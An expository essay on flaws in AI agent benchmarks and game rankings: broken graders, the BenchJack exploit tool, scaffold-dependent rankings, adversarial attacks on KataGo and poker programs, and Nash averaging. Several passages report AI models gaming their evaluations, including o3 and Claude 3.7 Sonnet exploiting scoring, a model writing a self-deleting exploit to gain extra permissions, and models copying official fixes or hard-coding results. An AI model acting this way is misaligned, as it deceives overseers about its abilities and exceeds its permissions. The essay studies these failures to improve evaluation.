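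A typical benchmark has between a few dozen and a few hundred tasks. An automatic check marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the score is the share of tasks passed. SWE-bench, for example, gives the agent a reported bug in real software and runs tests on its fix. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop, and the check is mainly whether the company's database ends up in the right state. As on Kaggle, entrants do not affect one another's scores, except in CodeClash, where models write programs that play each other. A narrow strategy can succeed by fitting the particular tasks or by exploiting a weakness in the check.

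*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argued that a benchmark's held-out test must be as general as the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. For a benchmark meant to measure only flight booking on one website, hidden bookings on that site are enough. A benchmark meant to measure web use in general should hold back whole kinds of web task, because otherwise developers can write special instructions for each kind they have seen. The paper surveyed 17 agent benchmarks and found that many had no suitable held-out test and no stated plan to add one.

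### Passing by doing nothing

Hiding tasks does not help if the check that grades them is wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks against two conditions: a task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and the check should pass only work that completes the task. Seven benchmarks violated the first condition and seven violated the second.

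τ-bench includes some requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The check for these tasks is whether the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline set, less than an agent that returned empty responses.

The airline set has 50 tasks. An agent that does nothing passes the 19 (38%) in which it should refuse the request, but it would be no use to any customer with a valid request. An agent that correctly handled 16 of the other 31 requests but wrongly granted all 19 would score 32% and rank below the agent that does nothing.

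Zhu and colleagues measured errors in several other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Write software | Agents could replace the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics processors | Test inputs were too similar | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Use websites | Loose text matching and an unvalidated AI judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
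| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Use a computer | Real websites had changed | 28 points too low |

In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, Daniel Kang gives an example from WebArena. When asked how long a route would take, an agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the benchmark marked this correct although the right answer was 63 minutes.

A small scoring error can change a ranking more than a large one if it helps some agents and not others. The OSWorld fault broke 13 of 46 browser tasks, but a task that no agent can pass does not affect the agents' order. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with manually checked tests, in which agents passed 5.2% of tasks with incorrect repairs. Correcting this would have changed 24% of the top 50 places.

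These faults can often be fixed. Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and used it to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark still in development. The revision removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

### Perfect scores without solving a task

In 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how high an agent could score on benchmarks by cheating. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that without solving any tasks, the team's program scored 100%, or close to it, on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld.

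The team followed this in May with *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes BenchJack, an auditing tool that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code, list its weaknesses and build a working exploit. The exploit must go through the normal test procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during the test. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine. It scored below 90% only on AgentBench, whose tasks vary more.

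The most damaging flaws were basic. In several benchmarks, the agent and the grader shared an environment, so the agent's work could interfere with the grading. Other graders relied on results that the agent could have altered, and some benchmarks left the answers where the agent could access them. Such a flaw often affected every task, so a single exploit could work on all of them.

Wang and colleagues also had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round, the original exploits almost stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. Two more rounds on those four reduced the share to under 10%, and to zero in WebArena and OSWorld, though both may still have exploits that BenchJack did not find. The other benchmarks had deeper problems that require a redesign, such as running the agent and the grader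 in the same process.

### Cheating in ordinary runs

BenchJack is designed to cheat, so its results show how vulnerable the benchmarks are, not how many published scores are false. The evidence from ordinary runs is patchier but includes clear cases. Wang and colleagues describe a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied the official fix from the project's history for about a quarter of its correct answers. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%.

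METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploiting the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs. The rate depends heavily on the task. According to Buntz, it reached 100% on certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function. Buntz also describes a later Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, which could not solve a task directly, so it wrote a self-deleting exploit that gave it extra permissions.

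*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader search for shortcuts in ordinary runs. The leaderboard, known as HAL, runs nine benchmarks through one testing program and saves a complete log of each attempt. The team used a language model to search the logs. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, it found eight cases in which an agent had come across the official answer online. That is about 2% of attempts, given 12 model settings and 33 tasks, and in at least two of the eight the agent carried on without using the answer. On two scientific programming benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code instead of calculating them.

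These counts may be too low. The team checked samples of the flagged behaviour, though not in the cheating category, and found that 87% to 100% of the flags were correct. Missed cases are much harder to check for because the logs are so long.

The search also uncovered a mistake in the official τ-bench scaffold, which gave models worked examples to imitate, including some from the test itself. The HAL team had to discard runs with this scaffold that had cost about $1,000.

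### What a pass rate leaves out

HAL's first results covered nine models and 21,730 attempts, at a cost of about $40,000. These were leading or low-cost models from 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the comparisons still show what a ranking by pass rate rewards.

Ranking agents by accuracy rewards guessing. AssistantBench instructs agents not to guess, yet some raised their accuracy by doing so, while Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right answer but withheld it because it was not certain. Web benchmarks also give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details while trying. In the τ-bench logs, agents paid for flights with the wrong card and exceeded a customer's budget. A pass rate doesn't show the difference between a harmless failure and an expensive one, which would matter to a company choosing an agent.

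A ranking by accuracy alone also ignores how much each agent costs to run, much as a Kaggle ranking ignores the cost of large ensembles. HAL therefore plots each agent's accuracy against its cost and marks the *Pareto frontier*, the agents that give the best accuracy for a given budget. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, paying for more reasoning did not improve accuracy.

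GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct scored 42% on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, and cost $171. Claude Sonnet 4 with another scaffold, Browser-Use, scored 40% and cost $1,577. Most of HAL's results come from a single run because repeating them would have been too expensive, so the two-point difference in score may be luck, though the ninefold difference in cost is not.

### The same models in different scaffolds

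It would be easy to conclude from that comparison that GPT-5 is the better and cheaper web-browsing model. The 2026 conference version of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* gives the accuracy of ten model settings on Online Mind2Web with each scaffold:

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42% | 32% |
| o3 | 39% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high reasoning | 37% | 39% |
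| o4-mini, high reasoning | 32% | 20% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 32% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 30% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 29% |

The two scaffolds have similar average scores (33.4% and 32.0%) but rank the models in almost unrelated orders. GPT-5 is first with SeeAct and sixth with Browser-Use, and the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.03, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. With 300 tasks, each model's score has a standard error of nearly three points. Chance could therefore explain some of the smaller differences between scaffolds, but not several gaps of ten points or more, which mostly vary by the company that made the model.

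A scaffold designed for one benchmark also tends to beat a general one on that benchmark. The HAL team wrote a generalist scaffold and compared it with specialised ones using 12 model settings. The specialised scaffold won 11 of 12 comparisons on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research.

On the SWE-bench tasks, o4-mini with low reasoning and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored 54% with the specialised scaffold. With the generalist scaffold, Opus scored 42% and o4-mini only 6%. A leaderboard that lists each model's best result would show them as tied, even though Opus works well with both scaffolds and o4-mini depends almost entirely on the specialised one. Someone who wants to repair software and can use the same scaffold would be right to treat the models as equal, but someone who wants a model for a different job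 would not.

### How reliable the rankings are

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scaffolds affect rankings across 22 benchmarks, including HAL's nine. By then, the HAL data had grown to 54 model settings and 13 scaffolds. The paper used *generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing that splits the variation in scores into parts with different causes. For example, it can separate pupils' ability from differences between the examiners who graded them.

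For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the formula is

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))

where t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, which is what the ranking should measure. MT is the variance that arises because different tasks suit different models, and MS is the same for scaffolds. E is what remains. Reliability runs from 0, when the ranking is all noise, to 1, when it contains none.

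A scaffold that helps every model equally does not appear in the formula, because it does not change their order. More tasks shrink MT/t and E/(t × s), but MS/s stays the same however many tasks there are. With illustrative values of M = 1, MT = 2, MS = 1 and E = 3.3, the results are:

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
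| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.73 |

Spreading the original 100 attempts over four scaffolds helps, but running ten times as many tasks with SeeAct alone hardly does, because the extra tasks only measure more precisely how well each model works with SeeAct.

Real benchmarks show the same pattern. Across the nine HAL benchmarks, reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 on Online Mind2Web to 0.841. Adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10 on any of them, and only to 0.153 on Online Mind2Web.

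Hardy and colleagues also calculated how well the ranking of models under one scaffold agrees with the ranking under another. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, but even 0.577 would be poor agreement for a leaderboard meant to rank models.

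Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. Someone who plans to use GPT-5 with SeeAct can therefore trust that combination's ranking, but cannot count on GPT-5 keeping its place in a different scaffold.

### Pooling different benchmarks

Benchmarks create the same problem as scaffolds if a ranking is supposed to cover many kinds of work. A model may be unusually good at airline bookings, and another 500 booking tasks would give it the same advantage 500 more times. In HAL's results, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was only 0.46. Even SWE-bench and USACO, which both involve programming, had a correlation of 0.09. (USACO uses competition problems, while SWE-bench uses faults in existing software.)

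Hardy and colleagues projected that drawing the same number of tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their formula divides the noise from benchmark-specific strengths by the number of benchmarks, while the noise from scaffolds and individual tasks stays constant if the total number of tasks does.

Working backwards from the two figures gives a rough idea of the size of each part. The variance due to benchmark-specific strengths must be about 1.06 times the variance due to lasting differences between models, and all other noise about 0.22 times. This implies:

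| Benchmarks, same total number of tasks | Projected reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 0.82 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few benchmarks. Beyond nine, testing with more scaffolds would probably be a better use of the money.

Pooling can also save money, because each benchmark then needs fewer tasks. Running all nine HAL benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71. That estimate leaves out the work of setting up each benchmark, which could take a person a week before HAL. It also treats benchmarks as equally informative, but removing CORE-Bench Hard increased the uncertainty more than removing any other. Near-copies of one benchmark would add little, and some game-theoretic ratings address this by giving duplicates less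 weight.

The team checked its pooled estimates against four benchmarks that it had not used to calculate them. On average, the estimates put about 89% of pairs of models in the same order as these benchmarks did, compared with 73% for a simple average of HAL scores. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models.

Combining different kinds of tasks in one ranking makes sense only if the ranking is meant to be general. A company that needs a coding agent would learn less about coding from a test of the same size in which some of the tasks are airline bookings.

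### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, March 2026), an earlier study, seems to contradict these findings because it reported that rankings stay stable when scaffolds change. The study tested whether a small set of tasks could replace a full benchmark, using eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. Ndzomga's preferred method removed 44% to 70% of the tasks by keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish between agents.

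To test the effect of changing the scaffold, Ndzomga set aside all the agents that used one scaffold, chose tasks for a short test using the other agents, and then ranked the excluded agents on those tasks. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation between the short test and the full one was 0.92. The short test was much worse at predicting the agents' scores than their rankings.

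The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Ndzomga compares a short test with a full test of the same agents in the same scaffold, while Hardy and colleagues compare how models rank in one scaffold with how they rank in another. On Online Mind2Web, Ndzomga's method used about a third of the tasks and achieved a correlation of 0.91 with the full results. GPT-5 ranked first with SeeAct and sixth with Browser-Use, and a short test that reproduced both ranks would match the full results in each scaffold. Ndzomga's result is therefore consistent with the high reliability that Hardy and colleagues found for complete systems.

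Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the short test is part of the full one. If every result were random, scores on 95 of 300 tasks would still correlate at about √(95/300) ≈ 0.56 with scores on all 300. The observed 0.91 is well above that, so the method works, but the short test is not an independent check on the ranking.

Dropping the hardest tasks is also a problem when agents are improving quickly, because the first agent to solve tasks that all the others had failed would get no credit for it. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark again after a large jump in ability.

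Ndzomga also argues that rankings are easier to defend than scores, because an error that affects all agents in the same way doesn't change their order. That holds for faults like OSWorld's broken tasks, but not for a fault that favours one kind of agent. In τ-bench, for example, an agent that does nothing passes the same 19 airline tasks on every run, for a score of 38%.

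## Champions tested by opponents built to beat them

BenchJack looked for ways to cheat benchmarks, while other researchers have looked for opponents that can beat strong game-playing programs under the normal rules. Tournaments rarely include such opponents, because most entries are designed to do well against the whole field rather than to beat one rival.

A system's *exploitability* is how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. In a large game nobody can calculate this exactly, but it is at least as much as the system loses to any opponent that beats it. If a poker program loses three big blinds per hand to some opponent, its exploitability is at least three big blinds per hand.

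### Poker programs that would lose less by folding

The best no-limit poker programs approximate an equilibrium strategy, which should at least break even against anyone. Lisý and Bowling devised a method called *local best response* to measure how far they fall short. It plays ordinary hands against a program, with one large advantage: it can ask the program how likely it would be to make each move with any cards it might hold. The method works as follows:

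1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. There are 1,326 possible pairs, minus those that include its own cards.
2. After each move by the program, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would make that move with it. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.
3. It calculates the value of each action open to it, assuming that the program may fold immediately but that nobody bets again.
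4. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

If w is its chance of winning and c is the cost of calling, then

value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × c

For a raise of a chips beyond the call, it also needs f, the chance that the program folds, and v, its own chance of winning if the program stays in:

value of raising = f × pot + (1 − f) × [v × (pot + a) − (1 − v) × (c + a)]

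Suppose a program is equally likely to have a strong, medium or weak hand. It bets 5 chips into a pot of 10 with every strong hand, no medium hands and half its weak ones. When it bets, its hand is strong with probability 2/3 and weak with probability 1/3. If the attacker's cards beat only the weak hand, calling gains 1/3 × 15 − 2/3 × 5, or about 1.7 chips on average. Raising by 10 would make the program fold its weak hands and call with its strong ones, so the attacker would average 1/3 × 15 − 2/3 × 15 = −5 chips. The attacker therefore calls, and profits because the program bluffs too often. If the program bluffed with only a quarter of its weak hands, calling would lose a chip on average and the attacker would fold.

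Lisý and Bowling tested two older programs from the University of Alberta and the programs that came second and third in 2016. The table gives each program's losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the last two columns, the attacker only checked or called until the final two betting rounds.

| Program | Attacker can only fold or call | Attacker can also bet the pot or all its chips | Attacker has 56 bet sizes |
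|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2013) | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

A program that folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Every program tested could lose more than four times that much, even though fewer than 24 thousandths per hand had separated the top three in their 2016 matches. The order also changed, since Act1 was the least exploitable of the four but had lost to Slumbot in the competition.

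Always folding is still a poor tournament strategy, because it loses the same 750 to every opponent, weak or strong. The test shows that these programs were poor approximations of an equilibrium. The tournament could not reveal this because no entrant knew how to exploit them.

Most of the losses came from treating similar hands as identical, which made the game small enough to solve. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but had prepared for only a few bet sizes. It beat the attacker when the attacker used only those sizes, but lost 2,403 when the attacker could use others.

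Lisý and Bowling did not test the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, but they expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its creators had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's limit on disk space.

### A weak Go player that beats KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself. During a game, it uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

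Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It ran KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies. Its first opponent was an early version of KataGo without search, and as it improved, it faced later versions and more search.

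The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost every game.

Training against the patched version produced a second adversary that used a different trick. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a search setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo only a little. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, where a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

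The adversary was nevertheless a weak Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Strong human players beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which in turn beats strong human players.

### Why ordinary play had missed the weakness

The second adversary starts by building a small group of stones that appears doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with a simple move, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture, when it is too late. According to Wang and colleagues, even someone who had played for only a few months might find the saving move.

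These rings are rare in normal games. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that its network evaluates a group's safety with a local method that fails on large rings. Self-play was unlikely to correct the error, because both sides shared it and neither was likely to exploit it. An opponent trying to play well would have little reason to try the trick, because setting it up means giving away much of the board. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness.

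Even if someone had entered the adversary in a tournament, the ranking might not have changed. Suppose KataGo wins 90% of its games against each of 18 programs and 3% against the adversary. Its average falls only from 90% to 85.4%, which could still earn first place. The adversary would probably finish near the bottom, since it won just 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. An instant run-off would soon remove it, and KataGo's average would return to 90%.

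### Three defences for Go programs

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with these rings. This eventually stopped the existing adversary almost completely. But after further training, the adversary used a variant of the same trick to win 47% of games against a newer KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was Wu's, which by then covered more kinds of ring. For the second, the team trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, it replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, to find out whether the old design caused the problem. The best new adversaries at high search won:

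| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with Wu's defence (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer version | 65,536 | 78% |

All three adversaries exploited rings of stones. Human players see the variations as much the same and find them about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. The transformer version had the weakness too, so the weakness did not depend on KataGo's original type of network.

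The defences did make attacks harder. The original adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 82% at one million, so it would probably have won between 82% and 97% at 65,536 visits against an undefended KataGo. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It used less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program.

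One adversary found an attack that didn't use rings. It beat a December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

### AlphaStar's league

Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was the cause, because a program that practises only against its equal may never explore certain positions. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its *StarCraft II* program, against a wider range of opponents in a league with three kinds of agent. *Main agents* played against themselves and against saved copies of other agents. *Main exploiters* tried to beat the current main agents, and *league exploiters* looked for strategies that worked against the league as a whole.

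An exploiter could succeed with a rush or another narrow strategy without playing well in general. When it found a weakness, a saved copy joined the pool, and the main agents kept playing against it until they learned to beat it. In the league, the search for bad match-ups was part of training, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for one after KataGo was finished.

People could still find weaknesses in an early version of AlphaStar, which was trained in a simpler league. In January 2019 the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz beat it by repeatedly flying two powerful units to its base and picking them up when its army returned to defend. AlphaStar kept pulling its army back and never got its own attack under way.

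More recent evidence on leagues is encouraging but limited. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers froze several trained agents and trained a new opponent to exploit each. Agents trained in a league, or by a related method called PSRO, were mostly harder to exploit than the agent they had started from. But the starting agent had trained in a single-player setting, so the experiment does not show whether a league is better than ordinary self-play.

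Ordinary self-play can also produce very good results. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent trained without a league beat the strongest human players of the strategy game Generals.io and stayed at the top of a public ladder for two months. Those players could adapt to the agent, so this is better evidence of robustness than a tournament against fixed programs. Two months may still be too short to expose a weakness, since KataGo's went unnoticed for longer.

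### Language models as the attackers

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write programs that beat a particular opponent. In each round, two models edit their programs, the programs play each other, and each model gets the game records to help with its next edit. Eight models competed in 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each, across six games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall but fourth at poker.

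According to the paper's summary, top models lose every round against expert human programmers. In the introduction's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails to win a single round against one expert's program. Results were more mixed in a newer experiment in the same paper. Yang and colleagues ranked human-written programs from weakest to strongest in two games, RobotRumble and Core War. A model had seven rounds to beat each program before moving up, and it had to win the seventh.

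| Model | Core War rating against models | Highest of 264 human programs beaten | RobotRumble rating against models | Highest of 58 human programs beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,641 | 205th | 1,423 | 43rd |
| GPT-5 | 1,199 | 201st | 1,293 | 51st |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,043 | 233rd | 1,044 | 54th |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260th | 1,092 | 57th |

GPT-5 mini beat all but the strongest human program in RobotRumble and all but the top four in Core War, where it had the lowest rating of all eight models when they played each other. Yang and colleagues call the rankings against human programs and against other models broadly consistent, but for these four models the order is almost reversed in both games.

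The two tests measure different things. A model can keep adjusting its program to exploit a human program, which never changes, whereas a rival model changes its program every round. A climb also ends at the first failure, so one opponent that a model handles badly can stop it even if it would have beaten many stronger ones. Each score is the best of five attempts, so luck matters more.

Reading an opponent's program did not always help either. When Yang and colleagues let three models see their opponents' code in Core War, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99% of rounds and its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 looked in 13% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points. The models also rarely won the round after a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but fewer than a third of those that followed a loss. Some of that gap is expected, though, because a model loses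 more rounds to strong opponents and then faces the same opponent again.

In *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent*, Zhang (2026) trained a smaller model on records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing BattleSnake, one of the six games. The trained model beat Qwen3 Coder Plus 12–0, excluding rounds spoiled by faulty programs, but lost 15–0 to Claude. All the models in these comparisons date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

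### Whether a purpose-built opponent is a fair test

The attackers had advantages that tournament opponents normally lack. Local best response had access to the poker programs' exact strategies. The Go adversaries could run KataGo's network as often as they liked and practise against a version that stayed fixed. Since nobody can play Go perfectly, Wang and colleagues accept that every program must have some weakness, so finding one is not surprising in itself.

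Their results are still informative because the winning strategy was simple and took little compute to find. The adversary used about 14% as much training compute as KataGo, so it did not win by training longer. It also would not have beaten good human players, so it was not a stronger program in general. The strategy soon worked without special access, too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

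The first Go adversary is easier to dismiss, because it relied on a scoring rule and a simple patch stopped it. For poker, whether the test is fair depends on what people expect from the program. An equilibrium strategy guarantees its result even against an opponent who knows it completely, so local best response is a fair test of how close a program comes to equilibrium. It would be a poor way to choose a program for winning money from beginners. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent trained partly against deliberately flawed opponents so that it learns to exploit them. The method assumes that those opponents do not adapt, and when they don't, average winnings matter more than exploitability.

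Worst-case strength matters more when opponents can choose how to play and have a reason to look for weaknesses, especially if they can try many times or if a single loss does serious harm. Running many copies of the same program adds to the risk, because a trick that beats one beats them all. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games can mostly ignore its trouble with rings of stones, but a company that offered a cash prize to anyone who beat it would have to take that weakness into account.

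### The cost of testing within a competition

Local best response is fast enough to use in a competition. With 56 bet sizes, 1,000 hands took up to eight hours, and Lisý and Bowling played 100,000 hands per test. A machine running 10 to 20 copies at once would need 40 to 80 hours to test each program. But entrants would have to supply programs that can report their whole strategy, not just choose a move. Lisý and Bowling asked the teams behind the top three programs of 2016 to take part, and only two could do so in time.

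Training an adversary in Go can take a lot of computing. The one that beat KataGo took 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or about three weeks on 100 of them. Testing 20 finalists this way would take more than a year on the same 100 processors. Smaller games can require much less. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against frozen versions of an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, and used the results to check that the agent became harder to exploit as it learned.

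Organisers could save money by reusing old adversaries, but this would mostly test whether entrants had prepared for them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took little computing, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) proposes MADRID, a method that uses less computing to search for situations in which an agent plays badly, without training a new opponent. Organisers could also publish entrants' code, as the AIIDE StarCraft contest does, and let rivals use their own resources to look for weaknesses.

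A failed attack is also weak evidence that a program is safe. Local best response won 5,062 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the 2013 Hyperborean when it waited until the third betting round to bet. It won only 619 when it could bet from the start, because it bet too much too early. In the nine-round Go experiment, some intermediate versions of KataGo seemed robust until the final adversary beat them too. Ranking entrants by exploitability would therefore partly reward those whose attackers happened to do badly. Organisers could instead give every attacker the same budget and publish each finalist's worst result next to the ordinary ranking.

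## Ratings that discount weak and duplicate opponents

Organisers can also reduce the reward for narrow strategies by changing how they combine existing results, without finding new opponents. An ordinary average gives every opponent equal weight, but some newer methods base each opponent's weight on the results.

### The results table as a game

The best known of these methods is *Nash averaging*, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in their 2018 paper on the limits of Elo ratings. Imagine two people who each pick an entrant from the results table, and whoever picks the one with the better record in that pairing wins the margin. They may also pick at random, for example choosing one entrant half the time and another the other half. An equilibrium is a mixture of entrants that no other choice can beat on average. Nash averaging rates each entrant by its average result against that mixture:

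rating of A = sum over all entrants B of (B's weight in the mixture) × (A's result against B)

Balduzzi and colleagues measure results by the log-odds of winning, but the idea is easier to see with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose the entrants are rock, paper and two identical copies of scissors:

| | v. rock | v. paper | v. scissors 1 | v. scissors 2 | Average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
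| Rock | – | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1/3 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | – | −1 | −1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Scissors 1 | −1 | +1 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Rock has the best average only because someone entered scissors twice. In the equilibrium mixture, rock and paper each have a weight of one third, and the two copies of scissors share the remaining third. Against this mixture, each entrant's wins and losses cancel, so all four get a rating of 0.

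The copies can split their third in any proportion, so this table has many equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the *maximum entropy* equilibrium, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible and here gives each copy one sixth. They proved that there is always exactly one maximum entropy equilibrium and that adding exact copies does not change the ratings.

Copies of one agent can also distort Elo's predictions about the others. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. With ten copies of B in the field, Elo predicts that A will beat C only about 63% of the time.

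### What happens to weak opponents

If one entrant beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every other entrant's rating depends only on its results against that one. The generalist described at the start won 55% of its games against the specialist and 80% against weak entrants, so its Nash average is 0, the specialist's is −0.10 and each weak entrant's is −0.60. These ratings stay the same however many weak entrants there are, so an entrant could gain nothing by submitting extra weak programs for its main program to beat.

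The same thing happens with the 2008 no-limit poker results. Hyperborean08 beat all three rivals, so it gets all the weight, and Tartanian2's large winnings from Ballarat no longer count. The resulting ranking matches the official instant run-off.

In a large field, the choice of ranking rule can greatly change a program's position. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained programs to play the card game Exploding Kittens and held a round robin for 50 of them, with each pair playing a 500-game match. The program that won the most games (58.5%) lost 11 of its 49 matches and ranked only eighth by number of opponents beaten. Its win rate ranged from 76% against its easiest opponent to 37% against its hardest. Another program won slightly fewer games (57.0%) but lost only two matches.

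Several entrants were snapshots of the same program at different stages of training, so the field contained many near-duplicates. Among the top 20 programs, 15% of the possible groups of three formed cycles, compared with the 25% expected if every match were a coin toss. Many matches were close, so some of these cycles may be due to chance, but in 26 of the 190 pairs the lower-rated program was clearly better head to head.

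In a separate play-off among 20 of the programs, the program that lost only twice in the larger event won all 19 of its matches. Nash averaging would therefore give that program all the weight and rate each of the others only on its match against it. This removes the reward for beating weak opponents, but it also ignores most of the match results.

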